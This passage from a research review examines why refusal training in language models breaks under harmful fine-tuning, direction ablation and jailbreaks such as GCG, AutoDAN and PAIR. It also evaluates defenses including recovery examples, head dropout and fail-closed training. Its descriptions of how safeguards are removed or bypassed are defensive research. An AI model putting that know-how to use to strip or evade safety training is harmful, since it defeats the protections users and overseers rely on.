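### The pull of pretraining

Pretraining uses far more text than safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this imbalance makes a model elastic, meaning that further training tends to return it to its pretrained behavior.

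Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. They consider one model that fits a large dataset, a small one and a small disturbance. As the disturbance grows, the fit to each of the first two changes in inverse proportion to its size:

(size of pretraining data) × (change in fit to it) ≈ (size of safety data) × (change in fit to it)

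They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the soft spring much more than the stiff one. If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the fit to the safety data would change on the order of 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and a model trained on all three datasets together. Developers train in stages, so the theorem gives a reason to expect elasticity in real models but doesn't prove that they have it.

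Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each version on the outputs of another. Training a later version on an earlier one's outputs gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. But some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721), and the loss also depends on how predictable the target text is.

In the other experiment, which is closer to safety training, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but their safety declined faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models being close to their pretrained state. The early decline was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

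Refusal can fall faster without a pull toward pretraining. A model that refuses more firmly assigns lower probabilities to harmful answers, so training on those answers produces larger gradients. Larger models may also learn faster from any data.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the movement more directly. They fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, another public set of harmless instructions, choosing either the examples with the largest gradients or ones near the median. After training on the large-gradient examples, Llama-3.1-8B had a KL divergence of 0.51 from the pretrained model and 0.14 from the safety-trained model. After training on the near-median examples, the divergences were 0.68 and 0.06. The large-gradient examples moved the model toward its pretrained behavior, but it remained much closer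 to the safety-trained model. Refusal can evidently weaken well before a model returns to its pretrained state.

### Where the explanations conflict

An older explanation, gradient conflict, is that some harmless examples happen to push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested it by ranking Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data. Even the 100 examples with the least conflict raised attack success to 52.7–54.6% in the three Llama versions, compared with 63.4–83.0% for random examples. Conflict made the damage worse but wasn't necessary for it. With a second ranking method, the low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones in one of the three versions. These results fit the curvature account, in which examples that look safe at first do harm later, although the low-conflict examples may still have had some conflict.

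Bach and colleagues give gradients a larger role. Llama's attack success rate was 15.1% after training on large-gradient examples and 4.9% after training on moderate-gradient ones. The two findings are compatible because Guo and colleagues ranked examples by the direction of the gradient and Bach and colleagues by its size. Bach and colleagues recommend that developers filter out large-gradient examples, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments, filtering by direction left most of the damage in place.

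Bach and colleagues also noticed that many large-gradient examples needed very short answers, as in classification. Safety-trained models tend to reply at length, so such examples may require an unusual first token, which is where fine-tuning should do the most damage if alignment is shallow. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* instead attributes the damage to similarity between the safety data and the fine-tuning data. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Alpaca questions that all called for lists raised its harmfulness score to 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for the 100 that most resembled harmful data. Models whose safety data resembled the later fine-tuning data were also less durable, by up to 10.33 percentage points.

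Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training lowered sharpness by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers, which conflicts with Springer and colleagues' theory that refusal lies in a region where a few directions have high curvature. These flatter models still lost their refusals after fine-tuning, so flatness measured before fine-tuning does not predict durability, at least when researchers compute it from refusals the model already gives with near certainty.

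Elasticity predicts that more safety training leads to a faster collapse. In Guo and colleagues' results, Llama and Qwen versions trained on 10,000 safety examples were somewhat safer after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples than versions trained on 256. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned on unsafe answers instead, but the pull back toward pretrained behavior should be present in both experiments.

### Does concentration cause fragility?

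The main link between these findings and backup mechanisms is the idea that refusal breaks easily because it depends on a few directions or components. If so, spreading it across more of them should make it more durable. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues state the idea most directly. They suggest that guard models concentrate their safety judgments in a few directions, which makes them efficient but brittle, and that Granite Guardian collapsed completely because its judgments were the most concentrated.

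Three guard models are too few to establish this, and they also differ in size, design and training. The main sign of concentration was that 77% of the activation change in Granite Guardian fell in the safety directions, compared with 51% in LlamaGuard. The researchers measured that share after fine-tuning, so it reflects the damage as much as the original model. WildGuard is a partial counterexample, because its refusals fell from 7 of 20 to 1 of 20 even though the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in its activations increased slightly.

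The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes in the safety directions, and Granite Guardian then refused 15 of the 20 prompts. This suggests those directions matter for its refusals. But limiting changes to them would probably help whether the judgments were concentrated or spread out.

Guo and colleagues' comparison of refusals with science answers has the same limitation. Refusal was more concentrated and more fragile, but the two behaviors also differ in how developers trained them, how varied the correct outputs are and how researchers score them. The constrained objective shows that refusal can fail at the first tokens, but not how many internal mechanisms control those tokens.

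None of these studies varied the concentration of refusal while holding other factors constant. A controlled test would apply the same fine-tuning to models that come from the same base model and initially refuse equally often and equally firmly, but differ in how many components refusal depends on. Without such a test, concentration remains a plausible cause of fragility, but the evidence so far shows only that the two occur together.

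### How to measure durability

Published attack success rates can differ widely between similar-sounding experiments. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 random Dolly examples and got an attack success rate of 9.8%. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 100 Dolly examples and got 66.9%. The teams used different training settings and different sets of harmful test prompts, so either number alone would be a misleading measure of the model's durability.

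Claims about defenses are just as sensitive. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reexamined two defenses. One, RepNoise, pushes a model's activations on harmful text toward random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the test with the same model, code and data, but shuffled the order of the examples. At two of the learning rates, the worst of five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

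The other defense, TAR, trains a model to withstand simulated attacks. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 training steps. It too failed when Qi, Wei and colleagues changed only the random seed. They found that a defense's apparent strength could also change greatly with a different implementation of the training program, small changes to the fine-tuning configuration, or a different prompt format in the test.

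Several seeds are therefore essential, and the worst run matters as well as the average. If an attack works in one run out of five, someone who tries it five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

To plot durability against the attacker's budget b, let

A(b) = the highest attack success rate that any tested attack reaches with a budget of at most b

Suppose model C has an attack success rate of 10% after 100 updates and 80% after 1,000, while model D has 30% and 35%. A test that stops at 100 updates would rank C as more durable. A useful summary is the smallest budget b at which the attack success rate A(b) passes a limit chosen in advance, counting only attacks that leave the model reasonably capable.

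Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) provide a good template in *A Few Steps Further*. They fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples at three learning rates and tested it at 21 checkpoints, spaced closely at first and more widely later. They ran the same attack on an undefended copy to show how much the defense added. At each checkpoint, they scored answers to 1,000 harmful prompts and tested general ability with 600 questions. The length of the attack mattered a great deal, since all 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they began with.

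Their design needs more seeds and datasets, since they used one seed per run and one dataset. It should also vary the number of different examples as well as the number of updates, because an attacker may be short of either. Early checkpoints from a long run are a poor substitute for short attacks, because the learning rate in a long run starts near zero and rises gradually. A run planned to last 50 updates could do more damage than the first 50 updates of a run planned to last 3,000, so testers should run both.

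The datasets should include harmful examples and several kinds of harmless ones, such as lists and short answers, which did disproportionate damage in earlier studies. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues note that published results for defenses are hard to compare because developers have not used a common standard evaluation. Testing every model against the same attacks, as TamperBench does with its nine attacks, would solve part of this problem.

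Researchers should test the judge by having people label a sample of replies from the fine-tuned models, then report how often the judge agrees with them. A judge that works well on intact models may fail here because fine-tuned models produce more garbled and off-topic text. The judge also needs a label for replies that are neither refusals nor harmful answers. Without one, a broken model like Granite Guardian will look either safe or dangerous, depending on which label is the default.

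The same chart should show capability, because an attacker gains little from a model that no longer works. It should also show over-refusal, which exposes a model that refuses everything and helps distinguish a general increase in compliance from a lost ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If fine-tuning reduces refusals of both kinds of request together, the model has become more compliant in general.

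No set of attacks covers everything someone with the weights could try. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest following safe makers, who do not claim that a safe is unbreakable. A TL-15 rating means the safe withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A durability claim should likewise come with the attacks, the data, the largest budget and the number of seeds used in the tests.

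## Training refusal into several mechanisms

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing, whatever mechanism it uses. To spread refusal over more of the model, researchers take away something it normally relies on, such as the first words of its refusal, half of its attention heads or its refusal direction, and train it to refuse anyway. With some of these methods, a single mechanism could still do nearly everything the training requires. The most direct method blocks every refusal direction found so far and trains the model to refuse without them.

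### Refusing later in the reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues changed only the training text. In their safety recovery examples, a harmful request comes first, then the opening of a harmful answer, and then, often in mid-sentence, a refusal. The training minimizes

α · E[−log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − α) · E[−log p(y | z)]

Here x is a harmful request, h a harmful answer to it and r a refusal. The second term uses ordinary instructions z and the original model's answers y to keep the rest of the model's behavior unchanged. The researchers set α to 0.2. In half the cases k was 0, which gives a normal refusal example, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. They applied this method to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests.

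The trained model still recovered from long harmful openings. With 40 tokens already written, the attack success rate was 4.5%, compared with 57.0% for the original model. The training also helped against attacks it had not included. The success rate of GCG, which searches for a string of odd-looking tokens to append to a request, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of prompts and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. General ability hardly changed. The trained model also lost slightly less of its safety than the original when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still broke its safety training.

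Coalson and Hong later tried recovery examples on five models and found worse side effects. After the training, Llama3-8B refused 74% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 2%, and its score for multi-turn conversation fell from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. The training barely worked on Gemma2-9B. An attack that reverses the word order of a request succeeded 82% of the time both before and after it.

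They looked into that failure and found that the attack reduced activity along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. When they restored the direction while the model wrote its reply, the attack never succeeded. Adding a random vector of the same size instead left the success rate at 80%. Gemma2-9B evidently still had one dominant pathway, and recovery examples had not changed that.

Extended-refusal fine-tuning has a similar aim and spreads the refusal signal over more of the tokens in a refusal. According to Young, refusals in models trained this way fell by at most 10% after direction-based edits, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models.

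Either method could succeed without creating a second refusal pathway. The same heads could check for harm at every token, in which case removing them would end refusal at the fortieth token as well as the first. Recovery examples could still help, because once a harmful answer is under way, the model can detect harm from the reply as well as from the request. A mechanism that uses the reply might catch a request whose wording hides its purpose.

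### Refusing in different words

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) argues that refusal ends up in so few directions partly because refusals start the same way.

The argument starts from the gradient on the residual stream after the last layer, when the first token of the target refusal is r:

g = W(p − e) = −w + Wp

The model scores each token with a column of W, and w is the column for r. The vector p contains the model's current probabilities, and e has a 1 in the position for r and zeros elsewhere. Training moves the activations against the gradient, and so toward w. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", training pushes the activations for every harmful prompt toward the same vector, while refusals with different openings push them toward different vectors.

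To measure the spread, Labunets uses stable rank. For a matrix M with one vector per row,

sr(M) = (sum of the squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

The singular values measure how strongly the rows extend along each of several perpendicular directions. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows point the same way and 4 if they are spread equally over four perpendicular directions.

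Labunets applies this to a matrix that records only how each refusal starts. It has a row for each refusal and a column for each token in the vocabulary, with a single 1 in each row to mark the first token. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the columns are perpendicular and their squared lengths are simply the counts of each opening. Those counts are the squared singular values. With N refusals, of which c begin with the most common token,

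sr = N / c = 1 / (share of the most common first token)

The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that use the most common opening. If 80% of the refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1/0.8 = 1.25, whether the remaining 20% share one opening or have twenty. Four openings used equally often give 1/0.25 = 4. Adding a few unusual refusals to a large and uniform dataset therefore barely raises the stable rank.

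This result is exact, but it describes only the training text. Labunets tested whether the spread reaches the layers that carry refusal in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with a billion weights and 16 layers. One test kept the prompts the same and raised the number of possible openings from 1 to 16. The stable rank of the gradients also rose, and it was about twice as high in layer 7, where ablating the refusal direction works well, as in layer 15.

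Labunets then trained the model to refuse forty harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings in equal proportions, and compared the models at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Models trained on more openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction removed fewer of their refusals. Over all of training, the largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 with sixteen.

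Labunets's experiment was small and used one small model, and a model can learn to refuse chemistry questions without learning to detect harm. The test was strict in one respect, because Labunets favored the attacker by computing the direction from the same prompts used to measure the damage. But the attack could remove only one direction.

That restriction matters because stable rank measures variation between prompts, while a backup has to work on the same prompt. Suppose half the prompts produce refusals along a direction u and the other half along a perpendicular direction v, with equal strength. The stable rank is 2. The average refusal direction lies halfway between u and v, and removing it leaves 71% of the length of each signal. This attack is weaker than it would be if all refusals shared one direction, but each prompt still has only one pathway, and removing both u and v would end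 all the refusals.

Varied openings take little effort to add, since they change only the wording of the training data, and they may well make the simplest attack less effective. Labunets considers them unlikely to be a complete defense.

### Refusing with half the heads missing

Huang and colleagues found that masking a few dozen attention heads could break refusal, and they tried to spread refusal over more heads with dropout. Each time the model processed harmful examples during training, they switched off each head with a probability of 0.5 and doubled the output of the rest to keep the expected total the same. The model had to refuse using the remaining heads. On harmless examples, all the heads stayed on. The training data were 256 harmful requests with the model's own responses, plus ordinary instructions.

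Dropout penalizes dependence on particular heads. If each head is dropped half the time, a refusal that needs all five heads works one time in 32, while a refusal that needs only one of the five works 31 times in 32.

The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after the training. The two AutoDAN attacks evolve fluent jailbreak prompts, SI-GCG optimizes a suffix, and the adaptive attack searches for a prompt using the model's token probabilities.

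| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen-7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

The side effects were small. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.2 points, and over-refusal on a difficult benchmark changed by less than 2.5 points in either direction. When Huang and colleagues repeated their masking experiment, the rate of harmful answers rose much more gradually as they removed heads.

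These improvements are large, but they are measured against the original models, which had not had the additional safety training. Some of the gain may come from the 256 extra examples of refusing rather than from dropout.

The role of the extra heads is also unclear. A model can withstand dropout even if no head, or small group of heads, is enough to produce a refusal alone. Suppose 100 heads each contribute 1 toward a refusal. If dropout turns each head off with probability one half and doubles the rest, the total is still 100 on average and usually within 10 of that. One signal divided among many heads would therefore do well in training, and would also produce the gradual decline that Huang and colleagues saw. All the heads could be writing along the same refusal direction. If they are, ablating that direction in the trained models would make refusal collapse, so this test would help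 settle the question.

### Refusing without the refusal direction

ReFAT and DeepRefusal both train a model to keep refusing while its refusal direction is ablated. Young reports that ReFAT cut the success of the ablation attack on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. DeepRefusal removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, and adds harmful openings like those in recovery examples. Young reports that DeepRefusal reduced attack success by about 95%.

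Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal alongside their own method. They left out ReFAT because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its published results. How well DeepRefusal resisted the attack depended on which direction they removed after training. In Llama3-8B, removing the usual difference-in-means direction gave an attack success rate of 16.0%, while removing a direction optimized for the trained model gave 37.5%.

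This is likely because DeepRefusal computes its refusal direction only once, before training begins. The model can learn to refuse along a second direction and then depend on that one instead, which moves the weak point without removing it. A developer couldn't tell from the training loss alone whether the refusal pathway had moved or gained a backup.

### Refusing without any direction found so far

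A developer can keep looking for the weak point to prevent it from moving. Coalson and Hong call their method fail-closed alignment, after safety systems that deny access when a part breaks, such as an electric lock that stays shut during a power cut. Ordinary refusal fails open, since a model that loses its refusal mechanism answers the request.

Their training repeats three steps, normally for ten rounds:

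1. **Find a direction.** The search starts from the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. It then adjusts the direction so that removing it suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal in the current model.
2. **Block it along with all the earlier ones.** The new direction joins a list, and the researchers remove everything on the list from the model's activations, at every layer and token.
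3. **Train the model to refuse anyway.** The block applies only to harmful prompts. On harmless ones the model runs normally and has to stay close to its original behavior.

The directions on the list can overlap, so removing them one at a time by the usual formula would subtract the shared part more than once. Take r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an activation h = (3, 4, 5). The part of h along r₁ is (3, 0, 0) and the part along r₂ is (3, 4, 0). Subtracting both from h gives (−3, 0, 5), which has a large component along r₁ again, only reversed. Coalson and Hong avoid this by first computing a set of perpendicular directions that covers the same space. With these as the columns of a matrix Q, the operator is

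h′ = h − QQᵀh

In the example, Q covers the first two coordinates, and the result is (0, 0, 5).

The third step minimizes the sum of two losses:

L_safe = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens, with all listed directions removed)

L_util = Σ KL(p_original ‖ p_current), with nothing removed

L = L_safe + λ · L_util

The first loss makes refusals y of harmful requests x more probable while the block is on. The second uses the KL divergence to compare the current model with the original at each token of harmless replies. The second loss is essential because a model can minimize the first by refusing everything. When the researchers removed the second loss for Gemma2-2B by setting λ to 0, the model complied with only 40.8% of harmless requests. They settled on λ = 1.

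The data consisted of 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, 200 of which sound dangerous. Each model learned from its own earlier replies. Training Gemma2-2B on fixed replies from other sources worked less well, perhaps because the model learned differences in style. Coalson and Hong kept the version of each model from the round with the lowest attack success rate on a separate set of prompts.

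They compared the result with four other defenses on five models of 2 to 14 billion weights. Two of the defenses were forms of adversarial training, which searches for a small internal change that would make the model answer harmfully, then trains the model to refuse despite it. Latent adversarial training changes activations inside the network, and the other form changes the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. In the table, the jailbreak column averages results for six attacks on five models, and the ablation column averages results for two ways of finding a direction in four models. The over-refusal column averages results for 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous.

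| Training | Jailbreak success | Success after ablating one direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 28.4% | 75.4% | 7.6% |
| Recovery examples | 11.1% | 12.1% | 41.2% |
| Adversarial, on token vectors | 4.5% | 5.5% | 53.6% |
| Adversarial, latent | 2.1% | 22.4% | 38.8% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 11.8% | 40.4% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 2.5% | 20.4% |

Fail-closed training had the lowest attack success in both columns, but its lead over latent adversarial training on jailbreaks was not statistically significant (p = 0.051). Its advantage in over-refusal is clearer, although its training included 200 other questions from the same benchmark, which may explain part of the difference. It also takes less compute than adversarial training, with about two forward and two backward passes per update instead of eleven of each.

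The averages hide some failures, such as the word-reversing attack, which still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma2-9B. On IBM's more recent Granite-4.1-8B, jailbreaks succeeded slightly less often against DeepRefusal (0.7%) than against the fail-closed version (1.9%), but DeepRefusal complied with only 64.9% of harmless requests on average, compared with 99.8% for the fail-closed version.

In Gemma2-2B, the average success rate of the four strongest attacks fell from 54.8% to 1.2% by the seventh round of training and then leveled off.

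### How much the joint ablation proves

The main evidence that this training creates backups comes from Llama3-8B. With all ten directions removed, attacks succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 97% in the comparison model, whose training had blocked only the latest direction in each round. In both models, five of the ten directions reduced compliance with harmless requests below 80% when the researchers added them one at a time. The models differed after removal, so blocking the whole list during training clearly matters, because a model that can reuse an old direction will do so.

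The 1% is less surprising than it seems, because the test repeats a training condition. In the tenth round, Coalson and Hong rewarded the model for refusing with those same ten directions removed. The result shows that something outside the ten can produce refusals, but not that each of the ten can do so without it.

When the researchers optimized a new direction for the finished Llama3-8B and removed only that one, attack success was 17%. Removing it raised attack success far more than removing all ten old directions together, even though the old ones were still in place. The model had probably come to rely partly on an eleventh direction that the training never blocked, and for about one prompt in six the others did not make up for its loss. In the same test, attack success on the other three models was 0% to 1.5%.

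A stricter test would continue the search on the finished model, adding each new direction to the list until refusal collapsed. The number of directions needed would be a more useful measure of redundancy than the result for any single direction.

Ten rounds may not have produced ten working directions. In Llama3-8B, the first five directions were clearly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but the last five showed almost no activity on either. Eight of the ten passed a statistical test for greater activity on harmful prompts, but even a very small difference can pass such a test if it is consistent. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds encoded refusal in nonlinear ways that a search for directions cannot capture.

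A direction could also have looked inactive simply because it was almost entirely a mixture of earlier ones. The search accepts a direction of length 1 as new if the part of it that lies outside the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001. The researchers subtracted the overlap with earlier directions before measuring activity, so they would have measured only the tiny new part.

Llama3-8B also still answered harmfully more than 80% of the time when the researchers wrote the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant reply for it. The same attack succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on the fail-closed versions of Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. A model with more refusal directions evidently may not use them once it has begun to comply. Coalson and Hong think some models may also need training on harmful openings.

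Results were more encouraging for neuron ablation, which the method had not trained against. In three of the four original models tested, removing neurons that mattered for safety could raise attack success to at least 85% while reducing general accuracy by less than 8%. The fail-closed models lost about 19% of their accuracy before attack success reached that level. This could mean that refusal now has more backups among the neurons. It could equally mean that refusal has gained no second pathway but shares more neurons with the model's other abilities, so removing it damages them more.

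### Resistance without deliberate backups

Adversarial training makes the results harder to interpret, because it resisted ablation well without requiring the model to refuse through several directions. In Llama3-8B, adversarial training on token vectors did slightly better than fail-closed training, with an average attack success of 6.8% after ablation compared with 8.5%. Training on recovery examples resulted in 9.0% in the same model, even though it doesn't intervene on the activations.

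Resistance to ablation also varied unpredictably between models. Latent adversarial training reduced attack success after ablation to 0.3% in Gemma2-9B but only to 46.8% in Gemma2-2B.

Adversarial training may create backups as a by-product. It may also strengthen one mechanism, so that enough of the signal survives an imperfect ablation, or change the mechanism's form, so that removing one direction from the activations no longer eliminates it. Young cites a study of a seven-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it in just as few dimensions. Low attack success after an ablation is therefore poor evidence of how many pathways a model has. The contrast between 1% and 97% is better evidence because the two models differed only in what the training blocked.

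### Several pathways or one detector

The fail-closed loop puts much more pressure on how the model produces a refusal than on how it recognizes harm, because every round uses the same harmful prompts and nothing requires the model to recognize them in a new way.

Suppose some early attention heads compute a harm signal, and a later MLP reads it and writes along r₁. Once training blocks r₁, the easiest way to restore refusal is probably for another component to read the same signal and write along r₂. Ten rounds of this would produce ten refusal directions that all depend on the same early heads. The model would still refuse if one or several of these directions were removed, but none of them would activate if a disguised request failed to trigger the harm signal.

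In biological terms, these would be near-copies that all receive their input through one narrow core, as in a bow-tie architecture. Degenerate pathways would rely on different evidence or different computations, so they would also have different weaknesses.

The block might also interfere with the detector, because it acts at every layer and removes any part of the harm signal that lies along a listed direction. But earlier work found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so much of the harm signal could survive.

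Measurements during jailbreaks partly support the idea of a shared detector. Coalson and Hong found that jailbreaks reduced activity along all five of Llama3-8B's active directions, by 10% to 58%, as one would expect if all five depended on the same earlier signal. They emphasize that some activity always remained, which explains why the model usually still refused.

The five directions did not fall equally, though. GCG reduced each by 10–15%. AutoDAN and PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, reduced the first two by 53–58% and the other three by 25–45%. Exact copies should have fallen by the same percentage under each attack. Components that depend on one detector but respond to different levels of its signal could still produce this pattern, so the five directions are probably not identical but may not be independent either.

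Results for PAIR also suggest that the training made the models better at recognizing harm. PAIR hides the purpose of a request, often inside a fictional scenario. Its success rate fell from 11–32% in the original models to 1–4% in the fail-closed ones. Coalson and Hong hypothesize that a model with more refusal features treats a wider range of concepts as harmful. Where PAIR still succeeded, the model had failed to recognize the harm, so a backup refusal mechanism downstream could not have helped.

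Researchers could test whether the refusal directions share a detector by leaving one direction active at a time and recording which prompts the model answers. If the directions are near-copies of one another, they would fail on mostly the same prompts. Researchers could also suppress the harmfulness direction in an early layer and check whether all the refusal directions become inactive.

To train distinct refusal pathways, developers would probably have to vary the evidence of harm as well as the output. One round could use plainly worded harmful requests, and another could use recovery examples, in which the harm is visible in the reply. Developers could also confine different rounds to different parts of the network, if the model has enough capacity.

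There is some evidence that refusal can depend on a small share of a model's units. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, sorted the units of several models by how much safety and general ability depended on them. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the 1.3% of units that mattered mainly for safety raised average attack success from 10.0% to 66.0%. Removing instead the 14.8% that the model barely used raised it only to 14.6%. Li and Kim call these barely used units redundant, meaning idle rather than duplicated.

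Li and Kim then took the original Llama-7B, which had no safety training, and taught it to follow instructions by updating only the 20% of units it used least. It scored 3.5 for the first turn of a conversation, compared with 2.8 when they updated every weight. Its MMLU score was lower, at 33.7% against 37.8%. They expect the same approach to work for safety training but did not test it on refusal. A refusal pathway built in such units would have its own weights, but it would still read from the same residual stream as every other pathway.

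## Checking whether backups against ablation also resist fine-tuning

Coalson and Hong tested their fail-closed models against jailbreaks, encoded requests, thousands of random respellings, and the removal of directions and neurons. They did not fine-tune the models on harmful data. Whether backup pathways would slow harmful fine-tuning depends on how the pathways combine.

### A toy model

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. A score z decides the reply, and the model refuses when z is above 0. Each pathway has one weight, w, and receives an input of 1 from a harmful request, so it contributes exactly w. The attacker fine-tunes the weights with a learning rate of 0.1 to minimize

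loss = log(1 + e^z)

This is the standard loss for a model that complies with probability 1/(1 + e^z). Its slope with respect to z is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

With a single pathway, z = w, and each step subtracts 0.1 × σ(w) from the weight. That is 0.098 when w is 4 and about 0.05 when w is close to 0. If the score starts at s, the number of steps until it reaches 0 is approximately

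steps = ∫ dz / (0.1 σ(z)) = 10 ∫ (1 + e^(−z)) dz = 10 (s + 1 − e^(−s))

with both integrals running from 0 to s. For s = 4 this gives 49.8.

If n pathways add their contributions, every weight has the same slope, so they all fall together and the score falls n times as fast. The number of steps is then (10/n)(s + 1 − e^(−s)).

If only the strongest pathway counts, z equals the largest weight, and each training step lowers only that weight. Another weight is then the largest, so the next step lowers that one. With four weights of 4, the attacker has to lower all of them, which takes 4 × 49.8 steps.

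| Design | Starting score | Score after losing one pathway | Steps until refusal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pathway of strength 4 | 4 | 0 | about 50 |
| Four of strength 4, added | 16 | 12 | about 42 |
| Four of strength 1, added | 4 | 3 | about 12 |
| Four of strength 4, only the strongest counts | 4 | 4 | about 199 |

All three designs with four pathways keep refusing after losing any three, so an ablation test would find four sufficient pathways in each. Under fine-tuning, however, the most durable design lasts 16 times as long as the least durable. A factor of four comes from the total strength the attacker has to remove (16 against 4), and another factor of four comes from training lowering one weight at a time instead of all four at once.

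Backups can make a model's refusal less resistant to fine-tuning. The model with a single pathway and the model with four weak ones both start with a score of 4, so they refuse equally firmly, but the one with backups fails in a quarter of the time.

The pattern doesn't depend much on the training rule. An optimizer that moved every weight with a nonzero slope by exactly 0.1 per step would need 40, 40, 10 and 160 steps for the four designs. The pattern does depend on how we measure the attacker's budget. If the limit is the straight-line distance the weights move, the designs need distances of 4, 8, 2 and 8, so the two with four strong pathways are equally durable.

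A transformer's residual stream is a sum, so the pathways' contributions add by default. The strongest pathway alone would determine the score only if a later component responded to the largest signal and ignored the rest, or if the backups stayed inactive until the main pathway failed, as some self-repair research suggests they do. An inactive backup contributes nothing to the score, so fine-tuning puts no pressure on it to change until it becomes active.

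Fail-closed training makes each new mechanism strong enough to produce refusals while the earlier ones are blocked. If the effects of these pathways simply add up, the model resembles the one in the second row of the table, which is slightly less durable than a model with a single pathway.

The directions that Coalson and Hong found survived some further training. In the finished Gemma2-2B, six of the ten directions still cut compliance with harmless requests below 80% when the researchers added them one at a time, and four did in Gemma2-9B. But the later rounds rewarded refusal and blocked the old directions on harmful prompts, so they put far less pressure on those directions than an attacker's training would.

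### Pathways that share a detector

Suppose that all the pathways read the same harm detector, whose output a starts at 1. With added contributions, the score becomes

z = a × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Deleting the detector sets a to 0 and ends refusal in every design, no matter how many pathways follow it. The detector is also a weak point under fine-tuning, because the slope for a is σ(z) times the sum of the weights behind it. With four pathways of strength 4 whose outputs are added, that sum is 16, so the first step lowers a from 1 to −0.6 and refusal fails immediately. The single pathway lasts three steps, and the four weak ones last four. The design in which only the strongest pathway counts also lasts three steps, compared with 199 when the pathways had separate inputs.

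The arithmetic is the same if the shared weight comes after the pathways, for example in a late layer that all their outputs pass through. But the toy model exaggerates the effect because its detector is a single weight that nothing else uses. A real harm signal is probably spread over many weights, some of which may serve other tasks that the attacker wants to keep.

There is some evidence about which shared part fails. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples, then trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the models' activations. In the late layers, the classifiers ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time, about as well as before fine-tuning. Yet the fine-tuned models answered 97% to 98% of harmful requests about cybersecurity.

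This fits Guo and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mainly breaks the link between recognizing harm and refusing. If they are right, a shared late stage would be more worrying than a shared detector. However, Tian and colleagues trained a new classifier for each version of each model. The original detector could have changed too much to work while other activations still separated the two kinds of request, perhaps just by their vocabulary. A stricter test would apply the original model's classifier to the fine-tuned model without retraining it.

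Pathways do not seem to separate well by topic either. When Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on general harmful examples, attack success on three sets of malicious-code requests rose to 92–98%, higher than after training on either of two sets of harmful examples about code. Backups that each covered a different topic would offer little protection if they failed together like this.

### Defenses against jailbreaks under fine-tuning

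A defense can work well against jailbreaks and still disappear quickly under fine-tuning. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to directly strengthen the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. They had found that different jailbreaks suppress different signals. A prompt that gives the model a lawless persona leaves the harmfulness direction active but suppresses the refusal direction, PAIR's rewritten requests do roughly the opposite, and requests hidden in computer code suppress both.

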